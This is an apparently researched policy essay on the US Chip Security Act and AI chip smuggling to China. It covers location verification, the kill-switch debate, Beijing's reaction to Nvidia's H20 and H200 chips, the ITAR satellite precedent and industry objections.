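A cap is a crude defence against smuggling because limiting Malaysia's chip imports, for example, limits how many chips smugglers can move through the country but also leaves honest Malaysian buyers short. Without caps, preventing smuggling depends more on knowing which buyers are honest. In the same week as the withdrawal, Trump toured the Middle East and announced several deals to send AI chips there, over the objections of some US officials, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

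*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (Mulligan, 2025) linked the new bills to the search for a replacement rule. This link is reasonable but can't be the whole explanation, because the Select Committee had recommended location checks in April and Foster described his plan two days before the BIS statement.

### Foster's first plan

Foster, an Illinois Democrat, designed several computer chips during his career as a particle physicist. On 5 May, Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) reported that he wanted to give the Commerce Department six months to write rules for tracking chips to make sure they were where their export licences allowed, and for preventing chips from starting up if they weren't properly licensed.

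Foster said the tracking technology was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's chips. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. Two people with direct knowledge also told Reuters that Google tracked the AI chips in its own data centres. This shows that tracking is possible, but it is easier for Google, which owns both the chips and the buildings. Nvidia would have to locate chips that belong to someone else, who might want to hide them.

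Tim Fist, who had worked on CNAS's plan for chip licences and was now at the Institute for Progress, another think tank, told Reuters that tracking would give only a country-level location. But he said BIS currently had "no idea" which exported chips to investigate first, and location checks would let it separate the chips that almost certainly hadn't been smuggled from those that deserved a closer look. That would help the bureau a lot, because it had about a dozen officers abroad.

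The start-up lock was similar to the operating licence in the CNAS plan, and a mistake in the licensing records could shut down an honest customer's chips. Reuters described the lock as more technologically complex than tracking, and Foster seemed to regard it as less settled. He wanted to ask chipmakers how they would implement it.

His allies were already more comfortable with tracking than with the lock. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the Select Committee, called on-chip location verification "one creative solution we should explore". John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman, said there was strong bipartisan support for making companies build location tracking into their chips. Neither man mentioned the lock in the statements Reuters quoted.

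### Two bills, almost the same text

Cotton introduced his bill, S. 1705, three days later, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee (U.S. Congress, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version, H.R. 3447, on 15 May, with Foster as co-lead. The other six original sponsors were Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi, Rick Crawford, Ted Lieu, Darin LaHood and Josh Gottheimer, for a total of four Republicans and four Democrats. Cotton and Crawford chaired their chambers' intelligence committees.

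The House and Senate bills have the same provisions, except that the Senate bill requires the Commerce Department to work with the Defense Department on its studies of further security measures, while the House bill leaves those studies to Commerce.

The bill identifies the products it covers by their export control classification numbers, the codes BIS uses for controlled goods. It lists 3A090 and 3A001.z for chips, 4A090 and 4A003.z for computers, and any similar codes that replace them. In practice, these are advanced AI chips and the servers that contain them. The bill's coverage would therefore change whenever BIS changed the performance limits behind these codes. The bill makes no exception for chips that aren't meant for AI data centres.

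The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on every covered product before anyone exports it, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. Commerce would still have to write the rule and decide how to phase it in. Chips already abroad would need location verification only if someone re-exported or transferred them, and a smuggler is unlikely to install it first.

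The techniques must be "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. This requirement and the six-month deadline suggest that Commerce would require software or firmware rather than fully hardened chips, which CNAS thought would take at least 18 months.

The bill defines a chip security mechanism broadly, as any physical security mechanism or one that works through software, firmware or hardware. Supporters took this to mean that chipmakers could choose the method, but the introduced text does not prevent Commerce from choosing for them. The bill also does not define location verification, so Commerce would have to decide how accurate a check must be, how often a chip must pass one, who would run the servers and what would happen if a chip failed.

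A separate provision covers reporting. Anyone with a licence or other authorisation to export these products would have to report promptly to the head of BIS after getting "credible information" of any of the following:

- The product is somewhere other than the location in the licence application.
- Someone has diverted it to a different user.
- Someone has tampered with it or tried to, for example by disabling or fooling the location check.

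The reporting duty depends on a licence or other authorisation, and the first two items refer to details in an application. Many chips sold to countries like Malaysia needed no licence at the time. Read literally, the bill would require a location check on those chips but might not require the seller to report a failed one. Commerce could perhaps have closed this gap in its regulations. The bill also doesn't settle whether a chip's failure to respond counts as credible information.

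The bill would also let Commerce verify the ownership and location of exported chips and keep a record of where each one is and who uses it. This is close to the chip directory Shavit proposed in 2023, but it is optional, and the bill provides no money for it or for following up reports. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether controls built into technology can substitute for institutional enforcement. BIS has so few officers that it would have trouble investigating many alerts.

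### The second stage

The bill's most open-ended provision would give Commerce a year to study what other security mechanisms might follow location checks, and to report to Congress. The study would have to cover ways to prevent tampering, ways to verify a chip's workload (the kind of computation it is running) and "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. For each method, Commerce would estimate the cost, the effect on the chip's performance, the risk of creating new security holes and the cost to a smuggler of defeating it on a large scale.

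If Commerce decided that any of these mechanisms were appropriate, it would have to require them on exported products within two years of finishing the study, and "prioritize confidentiality" in doing so. The Office of Senator Tom Cotton said in *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America’s Adversaries* (2025) that the longer timetable allowed for the years it takes to develop a new generation of chips. Commerce would also review new mechanisms annually for three years and recommend ways to make export controls more flexible for chips that had them.

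Modifying the functionality of a smuggled chip could mean slowing it down or disabling it. Commerce could therefore have imposed a kill switch by regulation at the second stage without another vote in Congress, although the introduced bill didn't itself require one.

### The kill-switch clause came later

Later descriptions of the bill often mention a clause about kill switches and geofencing. Neither the Senate nor the House text of May 2025 contains one. The clause appears in a draft substitute for the *Chip Security Act* dated 15 July 2025, two months after the House bill. (A substitute replaces the whole text of a bill.)

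The clause in the July draft is a rule of construction, an instruction on how to read the rest of a law. Under it, nobody could read the act as directing Commerce to require location verification built into a chip's hardware, anything that would undermine the chip's cybersecurity, or a mechanism that might hinder its capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This is weaker than a ban, because it doesn't clearly stop Commerce from deciding to require a kill switch.

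Other changes also made the bill easier for companies to comply with. The draft extended the deadline for requiring location checks from 180 days to a year and let Commerce limit the rules to products marketed for AI data centres. It also listed acceptable methods, including delay-based checks through a landmark server, periodic on-site inspections, and certificates from US-headquartered companies that kept secure control of the chips.

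The inspections depend on another small change in wording. The May version told Commerce to require that products be "outfitted with" a security mechanism before export, a phrase that doesn't naturally describe inspecting them afterwards. The July draft required only that they be "secured by" one. The draft also seems to drop the study of ways to modify illicitly acquired chips, though its markup is hard to follow at that point.

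The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025), published three days after the date on the draft, warned that opponents might misrepresent the bill as calling for GPS tracking, geofencing or kill switches, when it did "nothing of the kind". That was true of the location requirement, but it ignores the second stage of the introduced bill, in which disabling smuggled chips was one possibility. Nvidia later made the danger of kill switches a major part of its case against the bill.

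The table compares Foster's plan, as Reuters described it, with the bill introduced ten days later.

| Element | Foster's plan, 5 May | House bill, 15 May | What changed, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location tracking | Commerce writes rules to check that chips are where their licences allow | Commerce requires location verification on all covered products before export | Kept. Foster and Moolenaar both said the technology already existed |
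| Deadline | Six months | 180 days | Kept |
| Start-up lock | Commerce writes rules to stop unlicensed chips from booting | No lock, but Commerce studies ways to modify illicitly acquired chips and could require them later | Softened. Reuters had called the lock more complex, but the sponsors' announcements give no reason |
| Reporting by companies | Not mentioned | Licence holders report diversion and tampering | Added. The announcements give no reason |

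The lock may have disappeared when Foster began working with the Republicans. The House sponsors used almost all of the wording Cotton had published a week earlier, and his bill never had a lock. This explanation also fits the statements by Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi, who had endorsed tracking alone. But the surviving reference to modifying chips suggests that someone drafting the bill still wanted to keep the option of a lock.

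### Who wanted the bill

The sponsors gave somewhat different reasons for supporting the bill. In House Select Committee on the CCP's *Krishnamoorthi, Foster, Huizenga, Moolenaar Introduce Bill to Stop Smuggling* (2025), Moolenaar talked about shell companies that helped China's military and its surveillance of its own people. Huizenga wanted to preserve America's technological lead. Foster, who described himself as "Congress' chip designer", emphasised that the technical tools existed. According to Reynolds's *An Illinois Lawmaker's Plan to Block Global Chip Smuggling* (2025), he told S&P Global's podcast that data centres could confirm a chip was present by sending it cryptographic challenges, using features the chips already had.

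Supporters explicitly linked the bill to DeepSeek. The House announcement said the committee's recent report had highlighted the problem. In the opening statement at a Select Committee hearing on 25 June, the speaker, apparently Moolenaar, gave DeepSeek as an example of diverted US technology and then presented the Chip Security Act as a response (U.S. Congress, 2025).

The groups outside Congress that supported the bill don't always agree on AI policy. The Foundation for American Innovation favours faster technological progress and wide exports of American AI. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the advocacy arm of the centre run by Dan Hendrycks, who had proposed geofencing in *Superintelligence Strategy* two months before the bill was introduced. FDD Action (2026), the advocacy arm of a hawkish foreign-policy think tank, endorsed the bill in March 2026. The published endorsements date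 from July 2025 or later, so they show support for the bill but not who wrote it. Fist's comments to Reuters are the clearest sign of support from a policy group before the bills were introduced.

These groups united partly around the argument that better tracking would allow the United States to sell more chips. The bill's opening findings state that chip security could permit "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger, faster shipments to more partners. Cotton said the new measures would let the country keep expanding access to its technology without compromising national security.

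*Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, argues that BIS has two options without location checks. It can impose broad restrictions, which hinder smugglers but push foreign buyers towards Chinese chips, or it can approve more exports and accept more smuggling. With location checks, the paper argues, BIS could approve those exports and focus its investigators on the chips that fail the checks. The Diffusion Rule was an example of the first option, and the administration's new policy closely resembled the second.

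This is a good argument if the checks are reliable enough for officials to act on. The Foundation for American Innovation overstated how reliable they were. It put the median accuracy of delay-based checks at about 60 miles (97 km) and called this enough for "near perfect country-level accuracy". That is more than enough for a chip in Kuala Lumpur, but a chip in Lang Son is only about 15 km from China, and half of all readings are worse than the median.

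The bigger problem was that the bill didn't commit the government to allowing more exports. It offered only recommendations, the first of them up to two years after enactment, whereas the CNAS plan would have promised chipmakers better market access in return for security features. The July draft added the possibility of faster licensing for products with enhanced security mechanisms, but didn't guarantee it. The administration was already relaxing controls without asking for location checks in return, so Nvidia had little reason to accept a new obligation in exchange for access it was getting anyway.

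### Huang sees no evidence

On 17 May, two days after the House bill appeared, Jensen Huang told Bloomberg in Taipei that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China* (Droulers, 2025) reports that he had just been in the Middle East with Trump's delegation and welcomed the end of the Diffusion Rule. He said Nvidia's latest systems were too big to smuggle easily, since a Grace Blackwell system, with up to 72 GPUs, weighed nearly two tons. He also said buyers watched themselves carefully because they wanted to keep buying from Nvidia.

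Neither reason is very convincing. Smugglers mostly used freight, and two tons is an ordinary load for a freight company, even if it is too much for a backpack, as Huang said. Nvidia's chips were also available in much smaller servers. Being cut off by Nvidia would badly hurt an established cloud company, but it would hardly matter to a shell company that plans to disappear after one order.

Nvidia had also said publicly that it couldn't track its products after selling them, Reuters reported earlier that month. If that was true, the company would have had difficulty knowing whether anyone was diverting them. The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* (2025) framed the bill as a demand that Huang prove his claim, although both versions of the bill were already public when he made the claim.

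The Financial Times later reported more than $1 billion in smuggling during the H20 ban, which was in force when Huang spoke. Jeffrey Kessler, the Trump administration's head of BIS, did not share Huang's view. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes him as saying it was "just a fact" that smugglers were getting AI chips into China, and that BIS feared the cases it caught were "just the tip of the iceberg".

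## White House support, Chinese objections and foreign customers' trust (from July 2025)

The White House cautiously endorsed location verification on 23 July 2025. In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the Trump administration asked the Commerce Department and two White House offices to work with industry and "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features on advanced AI compute" to make sure that chips weren't in "countries of concern".

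The recommendation was only to "explore" location verification, with no deadline. It did not mention the Chip Security Act, and it was about finding chips, not disabling them. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls, Creative Enforcement* (2025) still connected it to the bill, and Transformer described it as a boost for the bill. The administration also wanted Commerce to work with intelligence officials on tracing diverted chips, and to increase monitoring in high-risk countries, especially those without a BIS officer.

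In the same plan, the administration said it wanted to sell American AI hardware to every country willing to join an American-led alliance. It warned that failing to meet those countries' demand would be "an unforced error" that sent them to America's rivals. Location checks would undermine these exports if they put foreign buyers off.

The White House had just let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China, and some observers doubted that it still cared enough about chip controls for the checks to matter. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that location verification makes sense only if the government wants to restrict China's access to chips, and that this desire "may not exist for much longer". He understated the case for the checks, because the much more powerful Blackwell chips were still banned and worth smuggling.

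### China summons Nvidia

On 21 July, before the plan came out, China's Ministry of State Security warned on WeChat that some foreign chips and devices might contain deliberate backdoors that manufacturers could use to turn on cameras or collect data. It suggested that people in sensitive jobs use Chinese chips and operating systems.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia on 31 July. According to the close English translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator said that Nvidia's chips had "serious security issues" and that US lawmakers wanted exported chips to have "tracking and location" features. It also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking and "remote shutdown" were "already mature". It told Nvidia to explain the H20's security risks and submit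 supporting documents.

Supporters of the bill had said that tracking was ready to use, and Foster had also wanted a start-up lock. The regulator conflated this with the claim that the H20 already had a backdoor. A proposal to add a lock to future chips isn't evidence that the H20 has one, and the regulator's statement offered no technical evidence of a backdoor. Nvidia denied that its chips had any, first in an email that evening and then in a post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*.

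A location check would also do little to an H20 Nvidia had sold legally in China, since the chip would be where it was supposed to be. The bill threatened smuggled chips most, and these probably made up a large part of China's AI computing power. So Beijing had a reason to discredit location checks even if it thought they were harmless, though there is no direct evidence that this was its motive.

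The timing suggests that trade politics may have played a part. The summons came days after US-China trade talks in Stockholm and two weeks after Washington allowed H20 sales again, as Chen (2025) noted in *For Nvidia*. Geopolitechs also mentions that senior US officials had publicly called the H20 a fourth-rank chip and said that selling it could hold back Huawei, which made people in China more sceptical about buying it.

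A summons is not a legal penalty, and the fines that might have followed, of up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), were tiny for a company of Nvidia's size. A formal cybersecurity review would have been much worse. In 2023 the same regulator failed the American memory-chip maker Micron after a seven-week review. Some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove Micron's products, and other Chinese companies became wary of buying them. Nobody was proposing to track Micron's chips, so Chinese officials didn't need a location bill to treat an American chip as a security risk.

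### Hidden trackers

Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that US authorities had been secretly putting location trackers in AI server shipments, but only in selected ones under investigation (Nation Thailand, *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, 2025). US agents have used such trackers for decades to follow other controlled goods, such as aircraft parts.

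The trackers were usually in the packaging, but two people in the server supply chain described a 2024 shipment of Dell servers that had large trackers on the boxes, smaller ones hidden in the packaging, and some inside the servers. Another person had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing trackers from Dell and Supermicro servers. Dell said it didn't know of any government programme to track its shipments, and Nvidia said it didn't install secret tracking devices in its products. Both statements could be true, because Reuters' sources didn't know who had installed the trackers or where along the route.

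Hiding trackers in servers is almost the opposite of delay-based location verification. Agents hide a tracker to catch a suspect, and it stops being useful when the suspect finds it. A chip's owner knows about a location check and has to cooperate with it. But a foreign buyer who reads that US agents have hidden devices inside servers may not care about the difference. The report made it harder for Americans to dismiss Chinese suspicions as paranoia, even though it contained no evidence of anything hidden in a chip.

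### H20 and H200 sales to China

By then, Beijing was already discouraging purchases of the H20. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August that Chinese authorities had spent several weeks sending companies notices against using the chip, with the strongest advice covering work related to government or national security. The notices went out before Reuters' story about the trackers, so the story can't have prompted them.

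H20 sales effectively stopped around August, and Huang said Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen to zero. It had once been about 95 per cent.

In December 2025, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, which is roughly six times as powerful as the H20. According to TradingPedia's *China Moves to Halt Nvidia H200 Shipments Amid Intensifying Chip Tensions* (2026), citing Reuters, Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million at about $27,000 each, which would total about $54 billion. Nvidia had only 700,000 in stock.

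Beijing then changed course repeatedly. In early January 2026, Bloomberg's sources expected it to allow H200 imports for commercial use, with conditions. According to a summary on SoylentNews, companies would probably also have to buy some Chinese chips, and the military, sensitive agencies, state-owned enterprises and critical infrastructure could not use the H200. Within days, Chinese customs told shipping agents that H200s couldn't enter the country. Officials told technology companies to buy them only if necessary, in terms so severe that one source called it "basically a ban for now".

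In March the policy seemed to loosen again. PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU* relayed reports that China had approved imports, and Nvidia restarted production. But by mid-May, no chips had been delivered. The United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026), but the buyers pulled back after guidance from Beijing. One source attributed this partly to unspecified changes on the US side. On 14 July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

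ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Tencent finally received some H200s in August. Most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. In practice this meant Hong Kong. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported that Hong Kong didn't have the electricity to run the chips.

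Figures released in November showed that US approvals far exceeded sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee disclosed that Commerce had approved shipments of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million that companies had requested, according to Arora's *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments*. In the three months to October, Nvidia's revenue from H200 sales to China was only $2.4 billion, about 2.2 per cent of its data-centre revenue, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. At $27,000 each, that would be about 90,000 chips. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had since halted all H200 shipments to China, including those Washington had approved.

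EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* claimed in mid-November that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. That is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue. At roughly $27,000 each, the chips would be worth about $16 billion, but Nvidia's H200 sales to China in the two quarters to October were perhaps $3.5 billion at most. The figure might be right if Nvidia hadn't yet counted most of the chips as sold, but it is doubtful without better evidence.

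### Security or industrial policy?

Beijing had at least two possible reasons to restrict Nvidia's chips. It might fear that the United States could spy on Chinese users or shut down their computers, and it might want Chinese companies to buy from Huawei and other domestic chipmakers. In January, Reuters' sources couldn't tell whether Beijing wanted to block the H200, help domestic firms or gain leverage in talks with Washington.

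The details of the restrictions suggest that security wasn't Beijing's only motive. Keeping American chips out of the military and sensitive agencies is an ordinary security precaution, and many governments would do the same with Chinese equipment. But making ByteDance buy Chinese chips alongside its H200s would only give Chinese chipmakers more customers, without making the H200s any safer. Beijing also prevented large technology companies from buying another Nvidia product, the RTX Pro 6000D, on the grounds that Chinese chips were now just as good, a reason that doesn't depend on whether American chips can be trusted.

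Some of the Chinese security fear was probably sincere, but it did not come only from the Chip Security Act. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported that Chinese officials worried about hidden vulnerabilities because the H200s had to pass through US territory. The chips took this route because Trump had demanded a quarter of the proceeds, which the government could legally collect only if they came through the United States. Officials who had read about the trackers in Dell servers might well have suspected that the chips could be tampered with on the way.

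The bill therefore explains only part of China's behaviour. It gave the regulator a reason to cite in July 2025, and perhaps a convenient one. But it did not become law in the next sixteen months, during which Beijing discouraged, blocked, allowed and again restricted imports. Industrial policy, bargaining with Washington and a general distrust of American technology explain those changes better.

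### Would customers leave?

The trust argument against the bill is mainly about customers outside China. Opponents say that if the United States requires location checks, foreign buyers will suspect it has hidden ways to control their chips, and will buy from Huawei or build their own. American companies would then lose revenue, and the United States would lose some influence, because software developers and other countries' AI industries tend to follow the hardware.

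A legal requirement would probably make some buyers more suspicious. Kellerman describes it as a large transfer of power to the United States, and expects Europeans to worry about chips as they did about the rumoured kill switch in the F-35. Telling these buyers that the bill requires only a location check doesn't help if they can't inspect the firmware that performs it. But dropping the bill wouldn't remove the suspicion. The F-35 rumour spread without any kill switch, and China had acted against Micron without any location bill. Nvidia also chose to develop its own location-checking software, which TRT World described in December 2025 as an update that customers could choose to install. This suggests that the company didn't think location checks would scare everyone away, but it doesn't refute the argument about a legal requirement, because customers might trust a feature they can refuse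 more than a compulsory one.

Suspicion would also have to be strong enough to change what people buy. China is the best test so far, because its regulator accused Nvidia publicly. Less than five months later, Chinese companies had ordered those 2 million H200s. Some may have ordered more than they needed because they expected shortages, but they clearly hadn't decided that Nvidia's chips were too dangerous to use. The main obstacle to buying was their own government. EconoTimes reported that a Chinese university's purchasing notice from October 2026 listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, roughly $60,000, more than twice the price in the reported orders. Buyers don't usually offer that much for something they distrust, though the notice doesn't prove that anyone delivered the cards.

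Customers elsewhere would need another supplier, and they have few choices. AMD is also American, so the bill would cover its advanced chips. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman writing in Townhall. But the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that Huawei was far behind Nvidia in total computing power in 2025, and Chinese customers want more chips than Huawei can make. Huawei may have some to spare for a friendly government's showcase project, but it couldn't replace Nvidia across the Gulf or Southeast Asia any time soon.

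Europe isn't close to supplying itself either. Kellerman notes that the €43 billion EU Chips Act aims to increase Europe's share of global chip production from 10 to 20 per cent by 2030, but that estimates put the likely result at 11.7 per cent. These figures cover all kinds of chips, and advanced AI accelerators would be harder for Europe to make than most. A European government that distrusts American chips will probably keep buying them for years while it pays for alternatives.

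Lost revenue is the easiest part of the argument to document, but no sale is known to have fallen through because of a location check. China used to provide 13 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, and Huang had estimated that the Chinese AI market would be worth $50 billion in 2026. Nvidia lost most of that business to US export bans and Beijing's import restrictions. It still had plenty of customers elsewhere. Its figures for the three months to October imply data-centre revenue of about $109 billion, nearly all of it from outside China.

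The trust argument is more plausible for influence, which is harder to measure. Tiahrt points out that customers who have invested in a competing system are difficult to win back. Their engineers write software for the new chips, and moving that software again costs money. A small loss of trust could therefore matter a great deal in ten years if Huawei becomes a serious exporter. For the next few years, though, the shortage of alternatives protects Nvidia from most of the harm the argument predicts.

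### Allied governments haven't said much

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a government in the Gulf, Southeast Asia or Europe formally objecting to the Chip Security Act. No large buyer in these regions seems to have said publicly that it would stop buying American chips if the bill passed. Kellerman's account of European fears, for example, relies on the general debate about "digital sovereignty" and quotes no government's position on the bill. If the bill seriously alarmed America's partners, some of them would probably have complained.

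Malaysia, the country most often named as a smuggling route, tightened its own rules. In July 2025 its trade ministry began requiring a permit for anyone exporting US-made high-performance AI chips from Malaysia or moving them through the country. The rule shows that Malaysia was willing, at least on paper, to help control where chips go, but it is not evidence of what the government thinks of American software checking on chips in Malaysian data centres. Permits and location checks would work well together, because honest exporters would apply for permits and the checks might reveal that a smuggler's servers had gone.

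This silence is weak evidence that partners accept the idea. Governments can complain privately, and may see no point in attacking a bill that might never become law. They also need Washington's goodwill. In November 2026, BIS began requiring licences for a list of countries that includes Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. A data-centre company in one of these countries has more to fear from losing its chip supply than from having to answer a signal from a landmark server. The trust argument may prove right about these customers, but so far its supporters have made it on their behalf.

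### The satellite precedent

Critics of the bill have a historical example of customers avoiding American technology because of export rules. In the 1990s, American satellite makers sometimes launched their satellites on cheap Chinese rockets. After two of these launches failed, the companies Loral and Hughes allegedly helped the Chinese work out why, and members of Congress feared that this had also improved China's missiles. In 1998, Congress used the defence authorization act to move commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's export rules to the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons, and removed the president's power to move them back.

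The new rules also applied to American parts in foreign satellites, so a European company couldn't launch a satellite from China if it contained even a minor American component. In 2002, the French company Alcatel Space began marketing an "ITAR-free" satellite, supposedly without any American parts that fell under the rules. The Space Review reports that Alcatel's market share rose from about 10 per cent in 1998 to more than 20 per cent in 2004, and estimates that American manufacturers had lost between $2.5 billion and $6 billion since 1999, mainly because of ITAR.

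Tiahrt voted for the 1998 law and now regards it as a mistake. He argued in 2026 that Congress would repeat that mistake by putting the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills into the NDAA.

People who make this comparison usually cite the fall in America's share of the satellite market, but they disagree on how far it fell. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Satellite Industry Reeling Under New Export Controls* (2000) used an industry association's figures, and an opinion piece in Breaking Defense gave a bigger drop. The most useful review, Hoffner's *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (CSIS, 2020), compared a 2007 government study with later industry data.

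| Where the figure comes from | US share before | US share after |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite Industry Association, in the Los Angeles Times | 75% | 45% in late 2000 |
| US government study of 2007, in Hoffner | 63% in 1996–98 | 41% in 2002–05 |
| CSIS, in Breaking Defense | About 70% | Under 30% by 2008 |
| Later industry data, in Hoffner | Not applicable | 69% in 2013 |

The figures probably don't all measure the same thing. Breaking Defense refers to "space commerce", which could include much more than building satellites. The last row fits the critics' case least well, because American manufacturers had 69 per cent of the market in 2013, more than before the law, and ITAR covered commercial satellites until November 2014. Studies that blamed ITAR tended to cover only the years before the recovery.

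Hoffner also notes that the industry records a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, usually at least three years after the customer orders it. If the Los Angeles Times figures use that method, most of the satellites behind the drop in 2000 were ordered before the law could have deterred buyers. The critics' case is stronger for 2002 to 2005, when many of the satellites launched had been ordered in the first years of the new rules. But those years also followed the dot-com crash. Iridium and Globalstar, two American satellite operators, went bankrupt, and a third company, Teledesic, cancelled a large constellation. Losing American customers probably hurt American manufacturers more than European ones, so the American share could have fallen even without ITAR.

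The law did hurt these companies. In the 2007 study, companies attributed $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006 to licensing problems, about 17 per cent of US foreign sales at the time. In a later BIS survey, 223 companies said that US export rules had encouraged foreign competitors to offer ITAR-free products. Companies that dislike a rule have an incentive to blame it for lost sales, but this many complaints are hard to dismiss. Satellite Today (2008) argued, reasonably, that both the rules and outsourcing had hurt American firms.

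The comparison with AI chips is weak in several respects. European satellite makers already existed in 1998 and could replace American parts, while a company avoiding Nvidia and AMD today would have much more trouble finding equally good chips. Owners of ITAR-free satellites could also launch them on China's cheap Long March rockets, and one American executive complained in Satellite Today's *ITAR* (2008) that his foreign competitors had this option and he didn't. An honest data centre would make no comparable saving by avoiding a location check, and the buyers who would gain most are those planning to send the chips to China.

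The burdens differ too. ITAR made companies apply for licences to export satellites and to share technical information with foreign customers, which could delay or kill a sale. Under the Chip Security Act, a customer would mainly have to let its chips answer a periodic signal. (That could change if Commerce later required mechanisms that disable chips.)

Tiahrt's best point is that the mistake took about 15 years to fix. Congress had written the satellite rule into law, so officials who decided it was doing harm couldn't change it themselves. The Chip Security Act would be more flexible than the 1998 law because it would leave the details of the checks to Commerce, but only Congress could remove the requirement itself.

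US investigators found that the Spacebus 4000, the most profitable satellite sold as "ITAR-free", had always contained American parts that needed export licences, which several suppliers had neglected to apply for. The manufacturer had scrapped its whole ITAR-free line by 2013. For Nvidia, this is less reassuring than the market-share figures, because it means a rival could profit by advertising chips as "free of American tracking" even if the description was inaccurate or the tracking was harmless.

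## The case made by Nvidia and the trade associations, and the replies (July to December 2025)

The industry had other worries about the Chip Security Act besides losing foreign customers. On 21 July 2025, seven trade associations wrote to Brian Mast and Gregory Meeks, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and asked them to consider alternatives before putting the bill to a vote. The signatories included the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which has an Nvidia executive on its board, and TechNet, which represents technology companies more broadly.

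The associations said nobody had tested location checks on a global scale or against people trying to defeat them. Before Congress required anything, they wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards body, to lead a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" (quoted in Transformer). They suggested no deadline for the review. They also thought Congress should first give the export enforcement agencies enough money, which BIS, one of those agencies, also wanted.

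The associations warned about having to track tens of millions of chips and servers, including those already in use. Nvidia had shipped only about 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips by that October, though the associations' figure might be right if it included gaming chips or several years of future sales. The bill also covered older exports only if someone re-exported or transferred them. The associations' stronger objection was that many data centres keep their machines off the internet for security. The May bill gave these sites no obvious way to comply. A draft substitute dated six days before the letter would have accepted on-site inspections, but the May bill was still the official text.

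In their letter, the associations warned that rushed security features might introduce vulnerabilities, but they didn't mention backdoors or kill switches. Nvidia raised those more alarming risks about two weeks later.

### Nvidia's post and the bill

*No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* came out in the first week of August, just after the Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia. Its author, David Reber Jr., was the company's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). He had to convince Beijing that Nvidia's chips contained nothing hidden, and he wanted to persuade Washington not to require anything of the kind.

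Reber objected to secret backdoors and to hardware kill switches that let someone disable a GPU remotely without the user's knowledge and consent. Hospitals use Nvidia's GPUs in CT scanners, and air-traffic controllers use them in radar systems. A hacker who learned to trigger a kill switch could shut down this equipment. Nvidia compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

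This is a good argument against kill switches, but the post never mentions the Chip Security Act or location verification. In that comparison, a location check would be more like letting the dealer find out roughly where the car is. Many drivers would dislike that too, but not out of fear that the dealer might stop the car while they were driving.

| | What Nvidia's post attacks | What the bill of May 2025 would require |
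|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Getting into a chip secretly, or disabling it | Finding out where a chip is |
| Does the user know? | No | Yes, since the requirement would be public |
| Can the user refuse? | No | Probably not, since every covered export would need the check and licence holders would have to report attempts to disable it |
| Form | Permanent hardware | Software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure |

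Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) pointed out that the bill wouldn't mandate kill switches. But in May, Foster had wanted a lock on the chip's start-up, and TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* treated Nvidia's post as a direct response to a lawmaker's plan for location checks and boot restrictions. The post is a much better reply to that plan than to the bill.

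A compulsory location check may not be a backdoor. In a delay-based check, the chip sends a signed reply to a request that its owner knows about. The check isn't hidden, doesn't bypass the chip's normal security, and doesn't give anyone access to the owner's data or control of the machine.

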